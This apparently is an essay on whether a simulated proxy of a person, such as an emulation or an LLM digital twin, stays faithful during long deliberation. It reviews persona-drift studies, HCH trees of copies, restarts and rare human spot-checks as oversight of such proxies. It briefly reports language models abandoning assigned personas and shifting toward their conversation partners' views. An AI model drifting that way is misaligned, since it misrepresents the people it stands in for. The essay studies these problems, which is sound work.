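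Personality may change more than people suppose over very long periods. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, followed up Scottish children whose teachers had rated them on six characteristics, including perseverance and conscientiousness. Sixty-three years later, 174 of them rated themselves and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. The simple correlations between the early and late ratings were too weak to distinguish from zero. But teachers and elderly people may use such scales very differently, which would hide some real stability. The study also started in adolescence, when people change faster than in adulthood.

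### Whether the original can see it coming

Before the scan, the real Ana might promise to accept whatever her copy concluded. *The End of History Illusion* (2013), by Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, casts doubt on how well she could foresee what she was accepting. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, while others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more past change than people ten years younger predicted for the same decade of life. In a smaller study, people would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band perform in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform now.

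Critics have pointed out that different people made the reports and the predictions, and that people may exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked the second possibility for personality, using a separate study that had tested the same adults twice, about ten years apart. The actual changes were closer to the changes people reported than to those they predicted.

A harder criticism is that the method could miss change that people expected. People filled in the questionnaire as they thought they would answer it in ten years. Suppose Ana rates tradition at 4 out of 6 and knows that she will move by one point, but has no idea whether up or down. Her best single guess is still 4. The researchers would count this as a prediction of no change, although she expected to change. The results may therefore overstate how much people underestimate change in general, but they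 suggest that people often can't say which direction they will change in. Ana would need to know the direction before she could sensibly approve her copy's future views.

### A long weekend of deliberation

Most changes in people's values over a lifetime don't come from sitting down to think about them. The experiment "America in One Room" comes closer to the kind of thinking Christiano had in mind. In September 2019, the organisers brought 523 registered voters from across the United States to a hotel in Texas for a long weekend. The participants read briefing papers with arguments for and against proposals on five subjects, discussed them in small groups with moderators, and questioned experts. They answered the same survey before and after, as did a control group of 844 people who stayed at home.

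In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report that after deliberation, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. On many of the most divisive proposals, the two parties moved closer together. About a year later, the participants' voting still differed from the control group's.

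So a few days of discussion can change some political opinions a great deal. In the terms of the model, this is a shared shift, and the control group makes it fairly clear that the event caused it. But everyone had the same briefing papers, the same rules for discussion and similar company. Different papers might have moved their opinions in another direction. The averages also can't show whether one person who went through the weekend twice, with no memory of the first time, would reach the same opinions both times. To test that, researchers would need to give at least two groups of similar people different papers, or the same papers in a different order, and compare their final opinions.

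The questions were also much narrower than the one facing Ana's copy. Learning how an immigration system works can change someone's mind about a policy without changing what they value.

### Five hundred days, not five hundred years

From June 2010 to November 2011, six men lived in sealed modules in Moscow for 520 days to simulate a flight to Mars. They had work, each other's company, and messages from outside, delayed as they would be on a real flight. Basner and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission to Mars*, tracked their mood, sleep and alertness. One man reported symptoms of depression in most weeks. The two who felt most stressed and exhausted accounted for 85% of the conflicts the crew reported, while two others showed almost no sign of trouble. All six had passed a careful selection process, so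 the results don't show how to pick someone who will stay well.

The Spanish climber Beatriz Flamini spent about 500 days alone in a cave near Granada, with one short interruption, and came out in April 2023. She had lost track of the date and thought only 160 to 170 days had passed. She said she had enjoyed her time there and hadn't wanted to leave. Her case shows that at least one person can stand that much solitude, though she chose it, prepared for it, and knew it would end.

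Neither case tested moral judgement. Five hundred years is about 350 times as long as either lasted. The oldest person on record died at 122, so nobody has observed a human mind with three centuries of memories, even one that lived among other people.

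## How simulated people change over long conversations

Researchers can't yet observe a brain emulation thinking for centuries, but they can test whether a language model in a long conversation keeps answering as the person it is supposed to represent. It often doesn't. For example, a simulated patient with depression may cheer up after a few kind sentences, and a simulated Republican may become more moderate while talking to another Republican.

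### How a model loses the part

Before each reply, a chat model reads its instructions, which include a description of the person it is simulating, and then the whole conversation so far. Its persona, the researchers' term for the character it is playing, comes mostly from the instructions. If the instructions are 1,000 words long and the conversation has grown to 19,000, the instructions make up only a twentieth of what the model reads.

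For each new word it writes, the model divides a fixed total of "attention" unevenly among the earlier words. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to the share that goes to the opening instructions. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as always replying in French or always sounding joyful. In 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, the copy being tested gradually stopped following its own instruction and even began to follow the other's, which it could only have picked up from the conversation. In a smaller model of the same family, attention to the instructions stayed roughly level during each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Li and colleagues suspected that this loss of attention causes the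 drift.

As the instructions lose influence, the habits and opinions that the model acquired in training may take over. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to simulate 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, each with a background story. They debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, and regularly rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. The ratings of another participant, whose only instruction was "You are an American", showed the model's own position. The partisans moved towards that position, even in debates without this participant. Pairs of Republicans also became more moderate, although like-minded people often become more extreme when they talk to each other.

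To test whether the model's leaning was responsible, Taubenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned another model, Mistral, on 2,000 answers written from one party's point of view. The simulated partisans kept the same background stories but now moved towards the new leaning.

The drift model used earlier for Ana's copies, without its noise, shows what this does to a proxy. If the resting point is the model's own leaning, m, a twin whose view starts at x(0) on a scale from 0 to 10 will, after t exchanges, have the view

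x(t) = m + a^t · (x(0) − m)

If m = 6 and each exchange closes a tenth of the remaining distance to m (a = 0.9), the twins of two people who start at 2 and 8 reach 4.6 and 6.7 after ten exchanges. After fifty, both twins are within 0.03 of 6, so they barely reflect the original difference between the two people.

The model's own earlier replies can also make it less like the person it simulates. If a twin of Ana writes one unusually cheerful reply, the next reply has to continue a text in which Ana is cheerful, so a small slip can grow. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly models follow what appear to be their own words. They showed simulated people an argument against their current position and varied only its stated source. When the argument was labelled as the simulated person's own previous turn, between 81% and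 93% switched sides, depending on the model. Jang and colleagues don't claim to know why. The models may be keeping their replies consistent, or they may be treating the argument as an instruction.

A chat model can drift from its trained manner too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked activity inside three models along a direction that separates the usual helpful assistant from other characters. The models moved away from the assistant most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and generally stayed stable in conversations about programming. Very long programming sessions may be different, since *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on one and found that drift was common but depended heavily on the model. Someone who asks a proxy to reflect on ethics for a long time is starting the kind of conversation in which models seem least stable.

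### Patients who recover too quickly

Developers would like to use simulated patients and students to train AI therapists and teachers, but a simulated patient who recovers after two replies isn't useful for this. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had three small models play patients, students with a preferred way of learning, and ordinary chat partners in conversations of 10 to 60 turns. A larger model judged whether each line fitted the character's starting description and whether it contradicted the character's earlier lines. The larger model also answered questions about the character based on the conversation, so that the researchers could check whether the answers still matched the description.

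When Llama 8B played a chat partner, only 62% of its lines fit the description of its character, but 99% were consistent with its earlier lines. A character can therefore become a different person without contradicting itself, and a reader who hadn't seen the description wouldn't notice.

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for lines that fitted the description. Its score for fitting the description rose by 58.5% when it played chat partners, 37.6% when it played patients and 20.6% when it played students, and stayed high in longer conversations.

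Much newer models still drift without such training. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026) reports on 1,200 conversations in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.6 played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four AI judges rated 18 symptoms in the latest turns, giving a total between 0 and 54. Without intervention, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Reminding the model of its persona slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

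Some of this drop may be realistic, since a real student might also show fewer symptoms once she had finished describing a bad lesson and moved on to other things. The experiment had no real students for comparison, but a drop of nearly three quarters within 14 replies is hard to explain by the change of topic alone.

Asking the model about itself might not reveal the problem. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing a character hardly changed their answers to questionnaires about themselves during a conversation, even though observers saw less and less of the character in what they wrote. If the operators of Ana's twin asked it every day whether it still worries about household bills, it could answer yes each time while giving bills less and less weight in its arguments.

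Drift is much weaker when the conversation keeps bringing the character up. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) found little drift when a script kept asking about situations relevant to the symptoms. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models kept to a persona better in conversations about the persona than in others, where they gradually returned to their ordinary behaviour. In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models played characters in stories. When they had an explicit description of the character, their portrayal of its knowledge, relationships and traits typically did not decline over a whole story. A long discussion of groundwater law would give Ana's twin far fewer reminders of who she is.

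### People and their twins in the same discussion

Nobody seems to have published a study that takes particular people and their digital twins through the same extended deliberation. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu et al., 2025) comes closest, with discussions lasting 25 to 30 minutes. The study put 2,788 Americans into 697 groups of four and gave each group a controversial statement, such as "Euthanasia can be justified." Participants first rated their agreement privately from 1 to 6 and explained their answer. In each of three rounds, they wrote a short public post and chatted with a different member of their group. They then privately rated their agreement again.

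The researchers gave each twin the demographic details, first rating, explanation and first post of the person it simulated, then let the twins continue the discussion among themselves. The standard deviation of private opinions shrank by 0.10 points in the real groups and by 0.34 in groups of twins that ran on Llama 3.1 8B. People tended to move towards the opinion of the first person they talked to, and the twins did the same but too strongly.

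In one case, a participant who distrusted the mainstream news because billionaires own it still distrusted it at the end, with a rating of 1. The participant's simulated twin announced "a change of heart", wrote hopefully about transparency and fact-checkers, and finished at 6. After Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on real messages from other groups, the twin also finished at 1. Fine-tuning brought groups of twins much closer to real groups overall. Their private opinions converged by 0.06, slightly less than people's, but the twins still didn't reproduce individual changes of mind very well.

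A simpler experiment gave similar results. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) made simulated twins of 341 people from demographic facts and a personality test. The people had rated a statement about immigration or fuel, seen other participants' ratings, and had a chance to revise their own. All the twins went through the same steps on twelve models. They generally changed their ratings more than the people had, and on eleven of the models they followed the other participants more closely. How much a twin changed its rating was only weakly correlated with how much its original had. The twins were based on very little information about their originals, so better information might have helped.

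Models also change their positions easily when they argue with real people. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who debated a chatbot barely changed their opinions, while the chatbot's position moved clearly towards theirs.

Comparing only people's first and last answers also misses how their beliefs change in between. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 try to persuade people and asked them for their belief after each of its messages. About half barely changed their beliefs. The rest changed a lot early on, then partly returned to their original views. An AI judge rated how human the conversations and belief changes looked. Real people averaged 80 out of 100, while a language model given simple instructions to play a person averaged 65. A simulator that stored its beliefs as explicit probabilities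 and updated them after each argument scored 81. However, this test only requires a simulator to look like a typical person, which is much easier than changing its beliefs as a particular person would.

### A simulated panel on nuclear power

The weekend in Texas described earlier was a deliberative poll. *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains that the political scientist James Fishkin designed these events to find out what a representative group of citizens would think if they had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. A simulation that could predict the outcome would be very useful as a proxy for considered judgement.

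Jang and colleagues tried this with South Korea's 2017 poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They created 498 simulated panellists from real survey records, using each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated panellists read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models, including two versions of GPT-6. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction among those who took a side.

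| Stage | Real panel | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 28.7–89.0% |
| After reading the arguments | 59.3% | 34.0–63.3% |
| After deliberation | 59.2% | 30.6–49.1% |

The real panel backed building the plant, but most of the simulated panellists opposed it with every model. All six models gave the real result correctly when asked directly, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference. Giving the plant a fictional name didn't make the simulations noticeably more accurate.

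The debate itself seems to have had little effect on the simulated panellists' final positions. In another version, each panellist wrote three turns without seeing anyone else's, and the final shares were within nine percentage points of those after a debate.

The comparison is limited because the simulated panellists had no experts to question and no moderators, and the real session lasted three days. The organisers also didn't publish individuals' later answers, so Jang and colleagues could compare only the overall shares. Many people on the real panel might have changed their minds in opposite directions while the overall share stayed at 59%.

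Jang and colleagues also held simulated debates on other Korean policy questions. Some groups started unanimous for one side, some unanimous for the other, and some evenly split. On six of the seven questions, all the groups ended close together, much as the formula above would predict. About half of the simulated people changed sides when nothing in the conversation stated their starting position, but far fewer did when they restated it in a single line.

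### The consistency trap

That one-line restatement would make a twin look more faithful, but whether the twin is more faithful depends on what the person would have done. Suppose three twins of Ana each spend a simulated year on the groundwater charge. As before, Ana herself would have changed her answer from no to yes because of the hydrologists' reports and her neighbours' dry wells.

- One twin loses the persona. It moves to yes because the underlying model favours environmental charges.
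- Another stays rigid. It keeps voting no and citing the water bill, whatever it reads.
- The remaining twin is faithful. It moves to yes because of the reports and the dry wells.

All three could produce a thoughtful transcript. In Jang and colleagues' debates, AI judges rated discussions on justification, respect and responsiveness, and those in which nobody changed sides scored at least as high as those in which 47% of participants did. The final vote doesn't distinguish the faithful twin from the one that lost the persona either, because both vote yes.

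Testers could tell the faithful twin from the one that had lost the persona by changing the evidence. If the reports showed that the groundwater was rising and the neighbours' wells were full, the faithful twin should stay at no, but the other would probably still move to yes. It would probably also reach yes if the testers replaced Ana's description with one of someone who hates every new charge.

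A score for consistency gets the order wrong. Abdulhai and colleagues' main measure is

consistency = lines that fit the starting description / all lines

Suppose each twin makes 40 statements about the charge, the starting description says that Ana opposes it, and Ana would have changed her mind after ten. The faithful twin changes its mind when she would, so only 10 of its 40 statements match the description and it scores 0.25. The rigid twin scores 1. Training that rewards this score would push the faithful twin towards rigidity. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes. This penalty matters little in one therapy session, because depression rarely lifts within an hour, but it matters more over a simulated year, when some patients should recover.

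Other measures have the same fault. *SPASM* (2026) defines drift as the distance in meaning between a character's later answer and its first one, so a change counts as drift even if the character has a good reason for it. Adding to Ana's description that she listens to evidence might help a little, but the judge would still have to know which evidence would persuade her.

Comparing the twins' final answers with people's is a better test, though it can still favour twins that never change their answers. Suppose 20 of 100 people change their answer to a yes-or-no question. If their twins start with the same answers and never change, 80 will match at the end. If 20 twins picked at random change, only about 68 will match. A proxy that always says yes outscored an exact copy for the same reason.

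Testers should therefore report what percentage of twins changed their answers, once for the people who changed theirs and once for the people who didn't. Both figures are 0% for twins that never change and about 20% for twins that change at random. If twins predict who will change, the first figure will be clearly higher than the second. Even exact copies wouldn't reach 100% and 0%, because some people's answers change through ordinary wavering.

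Researchers could run this test at a real deliberative poll. They would interview the participants beforehand, build the twins, and give them the same briefing papers. Each twin should also read what its human counterpart's group said, because Chuang and colleagues found that twins made larger errors when they had to continue from their own simulated conversation. A second set of twins should answer the survey again without deliberating. When Jang and colleagues did this with one version of GPT-6, 16% of the answers still changed.

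## Ways to keep a deliberating proxy close to its original

If 500 years of thinking would change Ana's copy too much, her operators could instead give the question to a fresh copy for one day and let her pass parts of it to other fresh copies, who would also have a day each. However much work the question took, no copy would have more than a day of experience after Ana's scan.

Starting over with a new twin might also help when digital twins lose their persona in long conversations. In the earlier formula, the twin that starts at 2 and drifts to almost 6 is only at 2.8 after two exchanges, so operators who started a new twin every two exchanges would keep much more of the original's view.

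### A tree of copies

The best-known version of this idea comes from *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018), which imagines a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question by perfectly imitating what Hugh would say if he could consult the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He considered it the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he thought it had plenty of problems.

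With Ana in Hugh's place, let H(Q, M) be the answer she gives to question Q after a fixed time, such as a day, if she can consult a machine M. HCH is a machine that satisfies

M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q

Since M appears on both sides, the definition only settles the answers if the consulting stops somewhere. One way to make it stop is to number the levels. Let M₀(Q) be what Ana would say with nobody to ask, and define each higher level by

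Mₙ(Q) = H(Q, Mₙ₋₁)

Every answer then depends on copies at level 0, who work alone. Another way is to let each copy ask only questions smaller than her own, by some measure that can't keep shrinking forever. A reader of Christiano's post suggested that copies could also pass down a count of how many times they had divided the question, and that a copy who got stuck could report that she had made no progress.

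If the consulting never stops, many different machines may fit the definition, or none. Suppose Ana passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats its reply. The condition becomes M(Q) = M(Q), which is true whatever the machine answers. If she instead reports the opposite of its reply to a yes-or-no question, no machine fits. Another reader imagined a machine that answers every question with a message that brainwashes anyone who reads it into repeating it. This machine would fit the definition, because Ana would repeat the message. Christiano agreed that HCH can have several solutions when the chain of questions never ends. He said that someone would have to rule out the bad ones, and that he wouldn't count on a method to find the right one automatically.

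### One question, two levels down

Suppose the operators ask whether the region should charge for pumping groundwater. The copy at the top decides she could answer if she knew three things: whether the wells will run dry without a charge, whether a charge would make people pump less, and who would end up paying. She sends these questions, and the operators pause her until the replies come back.

Three new copies wake up, each remembering Ana's life up to the scan and nothing since. The copy with the question about wells asks three more questions: how far the water level has fallen in twenty years, how much rain soaks back into the ground, and how much water people pump out. Three more copies look these up in the hydrologists' reports. They reply that the level has fallen nine metres and that rain replaces about 60% of what people pump. The copy above them concludes that the level will keep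 falling and estimates that the shallow wells will fail within fifteen years. The other two copies do the same with their questions. The top copy then reads three short replies instead of hundreds of pages, and votes yes. Thirteen copies have worked on the question, and none has existed for more than a day.

The copy studying who would pay asks about homeowners, farms and businesses but forgets tenants, because Ana has never rented. The real Ana would make the same omission, so this isn't drift. The other copies would probably forget tenants too, so using thirteen copies doesn't provide thirteen points of view.

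Nobody can imitate a person perfectly, so Christiano also defined versions that someone could build. In one, a prediction program forecasts what the person would say after consulting the same program. Such a system can't be more capable than its predictor, and he suspected it would be less capable.

Even the ideal version might not achieve very much. A reader asked Christiano what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. He guessed that it could start with someone who knew no calculus and arrive at general relativity, at least if the copies could also pass each other pointers to material. He added that most people are less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. A tree of that size contains

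1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ ≈ 1.1 billion

copies, who would do about three million years of thinking between them without any of them having time to take a course.

### How mistakes add up

Now suppose that each copy asks three sub-questions, and that this continues for four levels below the top. The tree contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 answers. If each copy is right 99% of the time when the replies she receives are right, and the copies' mistakes are independent, the chance that all 121 answers are right is

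0.99¹²¹ ≈ 30%

The operators could put every question to three copies and take the majority answer. At least two of the three would have to be wrong for the majority to be wrong, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance that all 121 majority answers are right is then about 96%.

Voting doesn't correct mistakes that all the copies share. Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from questions that every copy gets wrong in the same way, perhaps because of a flaw in the scan or a misleading report. The table shows the chance that all 121 answers are right.

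| Copies voting on each question | All mistakes independent | Half of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 96% | 54% |
| 11 | nearly 100% | 55% |

Voting works very well when copies make mistakes independently. In the tree with 1.1 billion answers, having a single copy give each answer would produce about 11 million mistakes, while having eleven copies vote on each would give a 61% chance of no mistakes at all. If the copies share the same mistakes, even a million voters would leave millions of wrong answers.

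These figures are too pessimistic in one way, because a wrong answer near the bottom may not affect the final verdict, and a copy higher up may notice that it conflicts with the other replies. They are too optimistic for open-ended questions, because copies can vote on a number or a yes-or-no answer but can't take a majority among three different essays.

### Thinking that may not split

Mathematics suits a tree of copies. One of Christiano's readers imagined Hugh trying to prove a conjecture. Hugh sees that he could prove it from three smaller results, so he asks copies to prove those, and each copy splits its result up again. Hugh can check a proof without knowing how its author found it.

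Other kinds of thinking may be harder to divide. If Ana spent a year living beside neighbours whose wells had run dry, she might come to care more about them, and reading another copy's paragraph about that year might not have the same effect. Expertise is a similar problem. A hydrologist notices what is odd about a report because she has read hundreds of others, whereas a copy on her first day doesn't know which questions to ask.

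Critics compare HCH to an enormous bureaucracy and point out that real bureaucracies are bad at this sort of work. Defenders answer that copies of one person all want the same thing, so they wouldn't have departmental politics. That is only partly true, since *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) points out that copies of a human brain might come into conflict because each would care about its own happiness. Critics also think shared goals aren't enough. A business owner and a lawyer who both want a good contract usually write a worse one than an owner who knows the law, because they have trouble explaining what they know to each other. HCH would have far more labour available than any company, so the copies could put much more effort into explaining things. Whether that would solve the problem is an empirical question, and there have been a few small experiments.

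In late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematical programming problems in relay, each working for ten minutes before handing their notes and code to the next person. Someone working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. On one problem, 41 people in a row failed to reach the answer, probably in part because of one wrong line of code that nobody had time to find. This was not a fair comparison with working alone, because the volunteers were new to the format and too few people worked on most of the problems. One volunteer recalled making the most progress when the previous person had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

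The research organisation Ought (2020) ran a more controlled test with reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. One person read a whole review and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. They supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, even if it was false, and another reader picked out quotations against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and rated how likely its conclusion was. The main claim passed only if every step did.

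When judges saw only the main claim, the method classified 55% of 49 claims correctly, which was no better than chance. It classified 65% correctly with one level of argument and 69% with two. But the researchers chose the rules for combining the ratings after seeing the results, separately for each number of levels, and two other rules they tried with two levels gave 59% and 55%. They couldn't tell whether the second level helped.

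Some mistakes came from lost context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could work this out, but no short quotation made it clear. Judges also often failed to notice that evidence was missing.

The ratings for a single step varied widely, so combining several judges should have helped. But the judges shared a tendency to believe what they read, and for most steps their average rating was above 50% even when the claim was false. Averaging more judges' ratings wouldn't have removed this tendency. The best rule that Ought found for two levels used almost the lowest rating that any judge gave each step.

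In this experiment, people who had read the whole review split the question, so it did not test what may be the hardest part of HCH, which is finding good sub-questions before anyone knows the answer. Copies of Ana would have to do this, but they would share her vocabulary and habits, so they might understand each other's notes more easily than these strangers did.

Language models can split questions too. In 2019 Ought built a system that used GPT-2 to break up questions such as "Which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last?" The system looked up the parts on Google, combined the results, and got about 30% of a standard set of questions right. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so that figure is mainly of historical interest. Questions that can be answered by looking up facts are also much easier to split than moral ones.

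### Ideas that spread through the tree

A copy might also reply with something other than an answer. Suppose a copy near the bottom is asked to look up rainfall, but becomes convinced of some alarming idea and writes that whoever asked the original question must hear about it at once. The copy above her may find this persuasive and pass it on.

In Christiano's ten-level tree, about a billion copies work at the bottom. If one in a million of them writes such a message, there will be about 1,000. Each has to get past eight readers to reach the copy at the top. If a reader passes it on half the time, about

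1,000 × 0.5⁸ ≈ 4

will arrive. If readers pass it on 30% of the time, the expected number is only 0.07. The messages that reach the top will therefore tend to be the ones that people find hardest not to repeat, whether or not they are true. This can happen even if every copy is honest and doing her best.

Digital twins may be especially vulnerable, since the simulated people in Jang and colleagues' debates usually gave way to arguments labelled as their own. In a tree of twins, every reply comes from another version of the same simulated person. Hiding each reply's source might help, but nobody seems to have tested this in a tree.

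Operators could also restrict replies to a number or a yes or no. This would block most dangerous messages, but it would also remove the context that the judges in Ought's experiment needed. Christiano accepts that, in general, making the person in the tree more guarded limits what the system can do but makes it more likely to reflect that person's interests.

### Restarting from a saved state

Operators can also use fresh copies without arranging them in a tree. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses how an institution could keep the same goals for millions of years. One suggestion is to store an emulation and restart it from its original state whenever an important or unfamiliar decision comes up, telling it only what it needs to know.

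Restarting removes whatever a copy has picked up from irrelevant experience. It works on random drift and also on a push that moves every copy in the same direction. In the earlier model, life in the room moved the copies' average view to 10. If the operators restart each copy after five steps, the average never gets beyond

(1 − 0.9⁵) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 4.1

Operators can also use a fresh copy to check whether an older one has drifted. They give the fresh copy a fair summary of the older copy's conclusion and reasoning. *AGI and Lock-in* treats it as a reason to suspect drift if the fresh copy is confident that the older one has broken a rule she never wanted broken. But she might object only because she hasn't yet followed the older copy's arguments, so her objection doesn't prove drift.

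A flaw in the scan will survive every restart, because it is part of the saved state. Restarting also can't prevent changes that come from the briefing. If explaining the case for wild animals takes ten years, the copy who judges it will be ten years past the saved state. The real Ana also goes on living after the scan. If the builders scanned her at 35, restarts will keep the proxy close to who she was then, but by 60 she may disagree with her younger self about a great deal.

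### Comparing copies that began alike

*AGI and Lock-in* also counts it as a sign of drift when copies reach different verdicts because of things they consider irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments. Operators can check for this by starting several copies from the same state and briefing them differently. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others, and then all the copies could discuss the decision. If the remaining differences are random, a majority vote among many copies will mostly remove their effect on the result.

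Agreement among the copies is weaker evidence, since life in the room may have shifted all their views the same way. The operators can detect some shared shifts by running copies in different rooms. Suppose the usual room shifts a copy's view by 1 at each step and a more sociable one shifts it by 0.5. In the earlier model, the averages settle at 10 and 5. With ten copies in each room, that gap is nearly five times its standard error, so the operators would almost certainly detect it. But they can vary only the conditions they think of, and some can't be varied, since every copy is software and, unless the operators deceive her, knows that her verdict matters.

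If the copies disagree about an argument however the operators present it, an institution sufficiently worried about drift could forbid its systems to consider that argument. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an extreme version that stops all progress in philosophy. The proxy would stay close to its original, but only because it had stopped thinking about the questions it was built to consider. The same report warns that these safeguards block changes that come from reflection as well as unwanted ones.

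### Asking the original

When the original is alive and well, the operators can ask her. Asking about every decision would make the proxy pointless, so Christiano proposes asking about very few. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes the procedure. Each time the system needs a judgement, it tosses a coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. If it does, the system consults her. Whatever the result of the toss, the system acts on its prediction of what she would say if the coin had come up heads. It can't tell in advance which of its predictions somebody will check.

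Because the person answers so rarely, she can take hours or days over each answer. The proxy would then predict her careful judgement instead of her first reaction. Christiano also suggests a test for decisions that people make quickly or under emotional pressure. Researchers would record the circumstances of such a decision, have someone deliberate about it at length afterwards, and check whether the machine or the hurried human had better predicted the outcome of that deliberation.

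The probability of consulting the real person can't fall to zero, because the person needs practice and the system needs real answers to learn from. Someone who answers once in a century may forget how to do the job, though one person could stay in practice by supervising thousands of machines. A strong predictor needs far fewer real answers than a weak one because it can infer a lot from other information. For example, it could infer that someone who asks it to be careful with some boxes will presumably object to a plan that involves dropping them.

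Consulting the original can expose kinds of drift that the other methods miss, including a flaw in the scan or a push that affects every copy. It works only for questions she can understand today, and it is slow to reveal rare mistakes. With a probability of 0.001%, ten million decisions include about 100 consultations. If the proxy is wrong about 1% of decisions, it makes 100,000 mistakes, but the chance that none of them is among the 100 she checks is

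0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

In 2015 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how safe such a system would be. They called an AI that carries out a person's short-term instructions a "genie", and one that mostly predicts those instructions a "pseudo-genie". Christiano claimed that the pseudo-genie would fail catastrophically only if it made a wrong prediction or if the genie would have failed too. He also made the stronger claim that, if the person behaves sensibly, the wrong prediction would have to be obvious and bad.

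Yudkowsky (2015) accepted the weaker claim as long as nothing else changes, but doubted that it would be much use. He expected that most such systems would not predict people accurately enough at the most critical moments. The replacement might also change the person's behaviour. When the system consults her about the hundredth decision, she won't have lived through the previous 99, and might answer differently than if she had.

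He argued against the stronger claim by imagining ten barrels that a person can look into but a machine can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth contains white balls. The machine predicts "red", which is reasonable given the person's earlier answers but an absurd mistake to the person.

Small errors worried him more. Suppose there is a warning that a person would give in about one round out of 100. A machine that always predicts the most likely response never gives the warning, and it is right 99% of the time. If the rounds are independent, the real person would give the warning at least once in 100 rounds with probability

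1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and almost certainly within 1,000. The machine could avoid this particular fault by choosing its responses at random with the right probabilities. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that if the person has been silent for 99 rounds and normally speaks at least once in 100, a good predictor should expect the warning in the last one. But a less complete predictor might miss it, and there might be no last round, only a gradual decline over a million simulated ones.

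Christiano thought that errors of this kind would usually be regrettable rather than disastrous. Even a system that often mispredicted a person's wishes would be very unlikely to predict that she would order something that obviously led to her death. This argument is less reassuring about drift than about catastrophe, because a proxy could avoid every order that Ana would find horrifying and still, over a million decisions, end up with priorities she doesn't share.

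### Using different people

Operators could also scan many people and compare their copies. People make different mistakes, so a second person is more likely to notice what the first one missed, as the fingerprint study suggested.

If only Ana's copies become indifferent to pain after a century, the likely cause is her scan or something about her. If copies of twenty very different people all become indifferent, the cause is more likely to be the room, or an argument that nearly everyone finds convincing. Operators can't distinguish between those two causes with this comparison, and they can miss anything that affects all twenty equally, such as a shared set of briefing papers.

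Copies of other people on a panel might remind Ana's copies about tenants, and she might be glad of it. But if the operators take a vote, they get the panel's judgement rather than Ana's. Someone who wants to know what Ana would think can use the other copies to question hers, but should not let them outvote hers.

### What the operators would owe the copies

Yudkowsky thought that predictions might become accurate enough if the machine examined a person's brain in extreme detail, but that this would cause "some amount of mindcrime". He means wrongs done to minds that exist only inside a computation. The methods in this section would involve running, resetting and deleting a great many copies, which needs a justification if the copies are conscious and can suffer.

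Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma, whose makers want her to be safe and useful. They erase her memory when she makes a choice they dislike, and often at other times too. They roll her back to a moment when she works well, such as just after a nap, and let her split problems among copies that exist only long enough to report a solution. Before releasing her to the public, they put her through about ten million years of subjective experience. Bradley and Saad list ten ways this plausibly wrongs her, including how her makers create her, deceive her, confine her, make her suffer and destroy her copies. They think there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such beings until someone has dealt with these problems, though they don't rule out that an emulation could be treated ethically.

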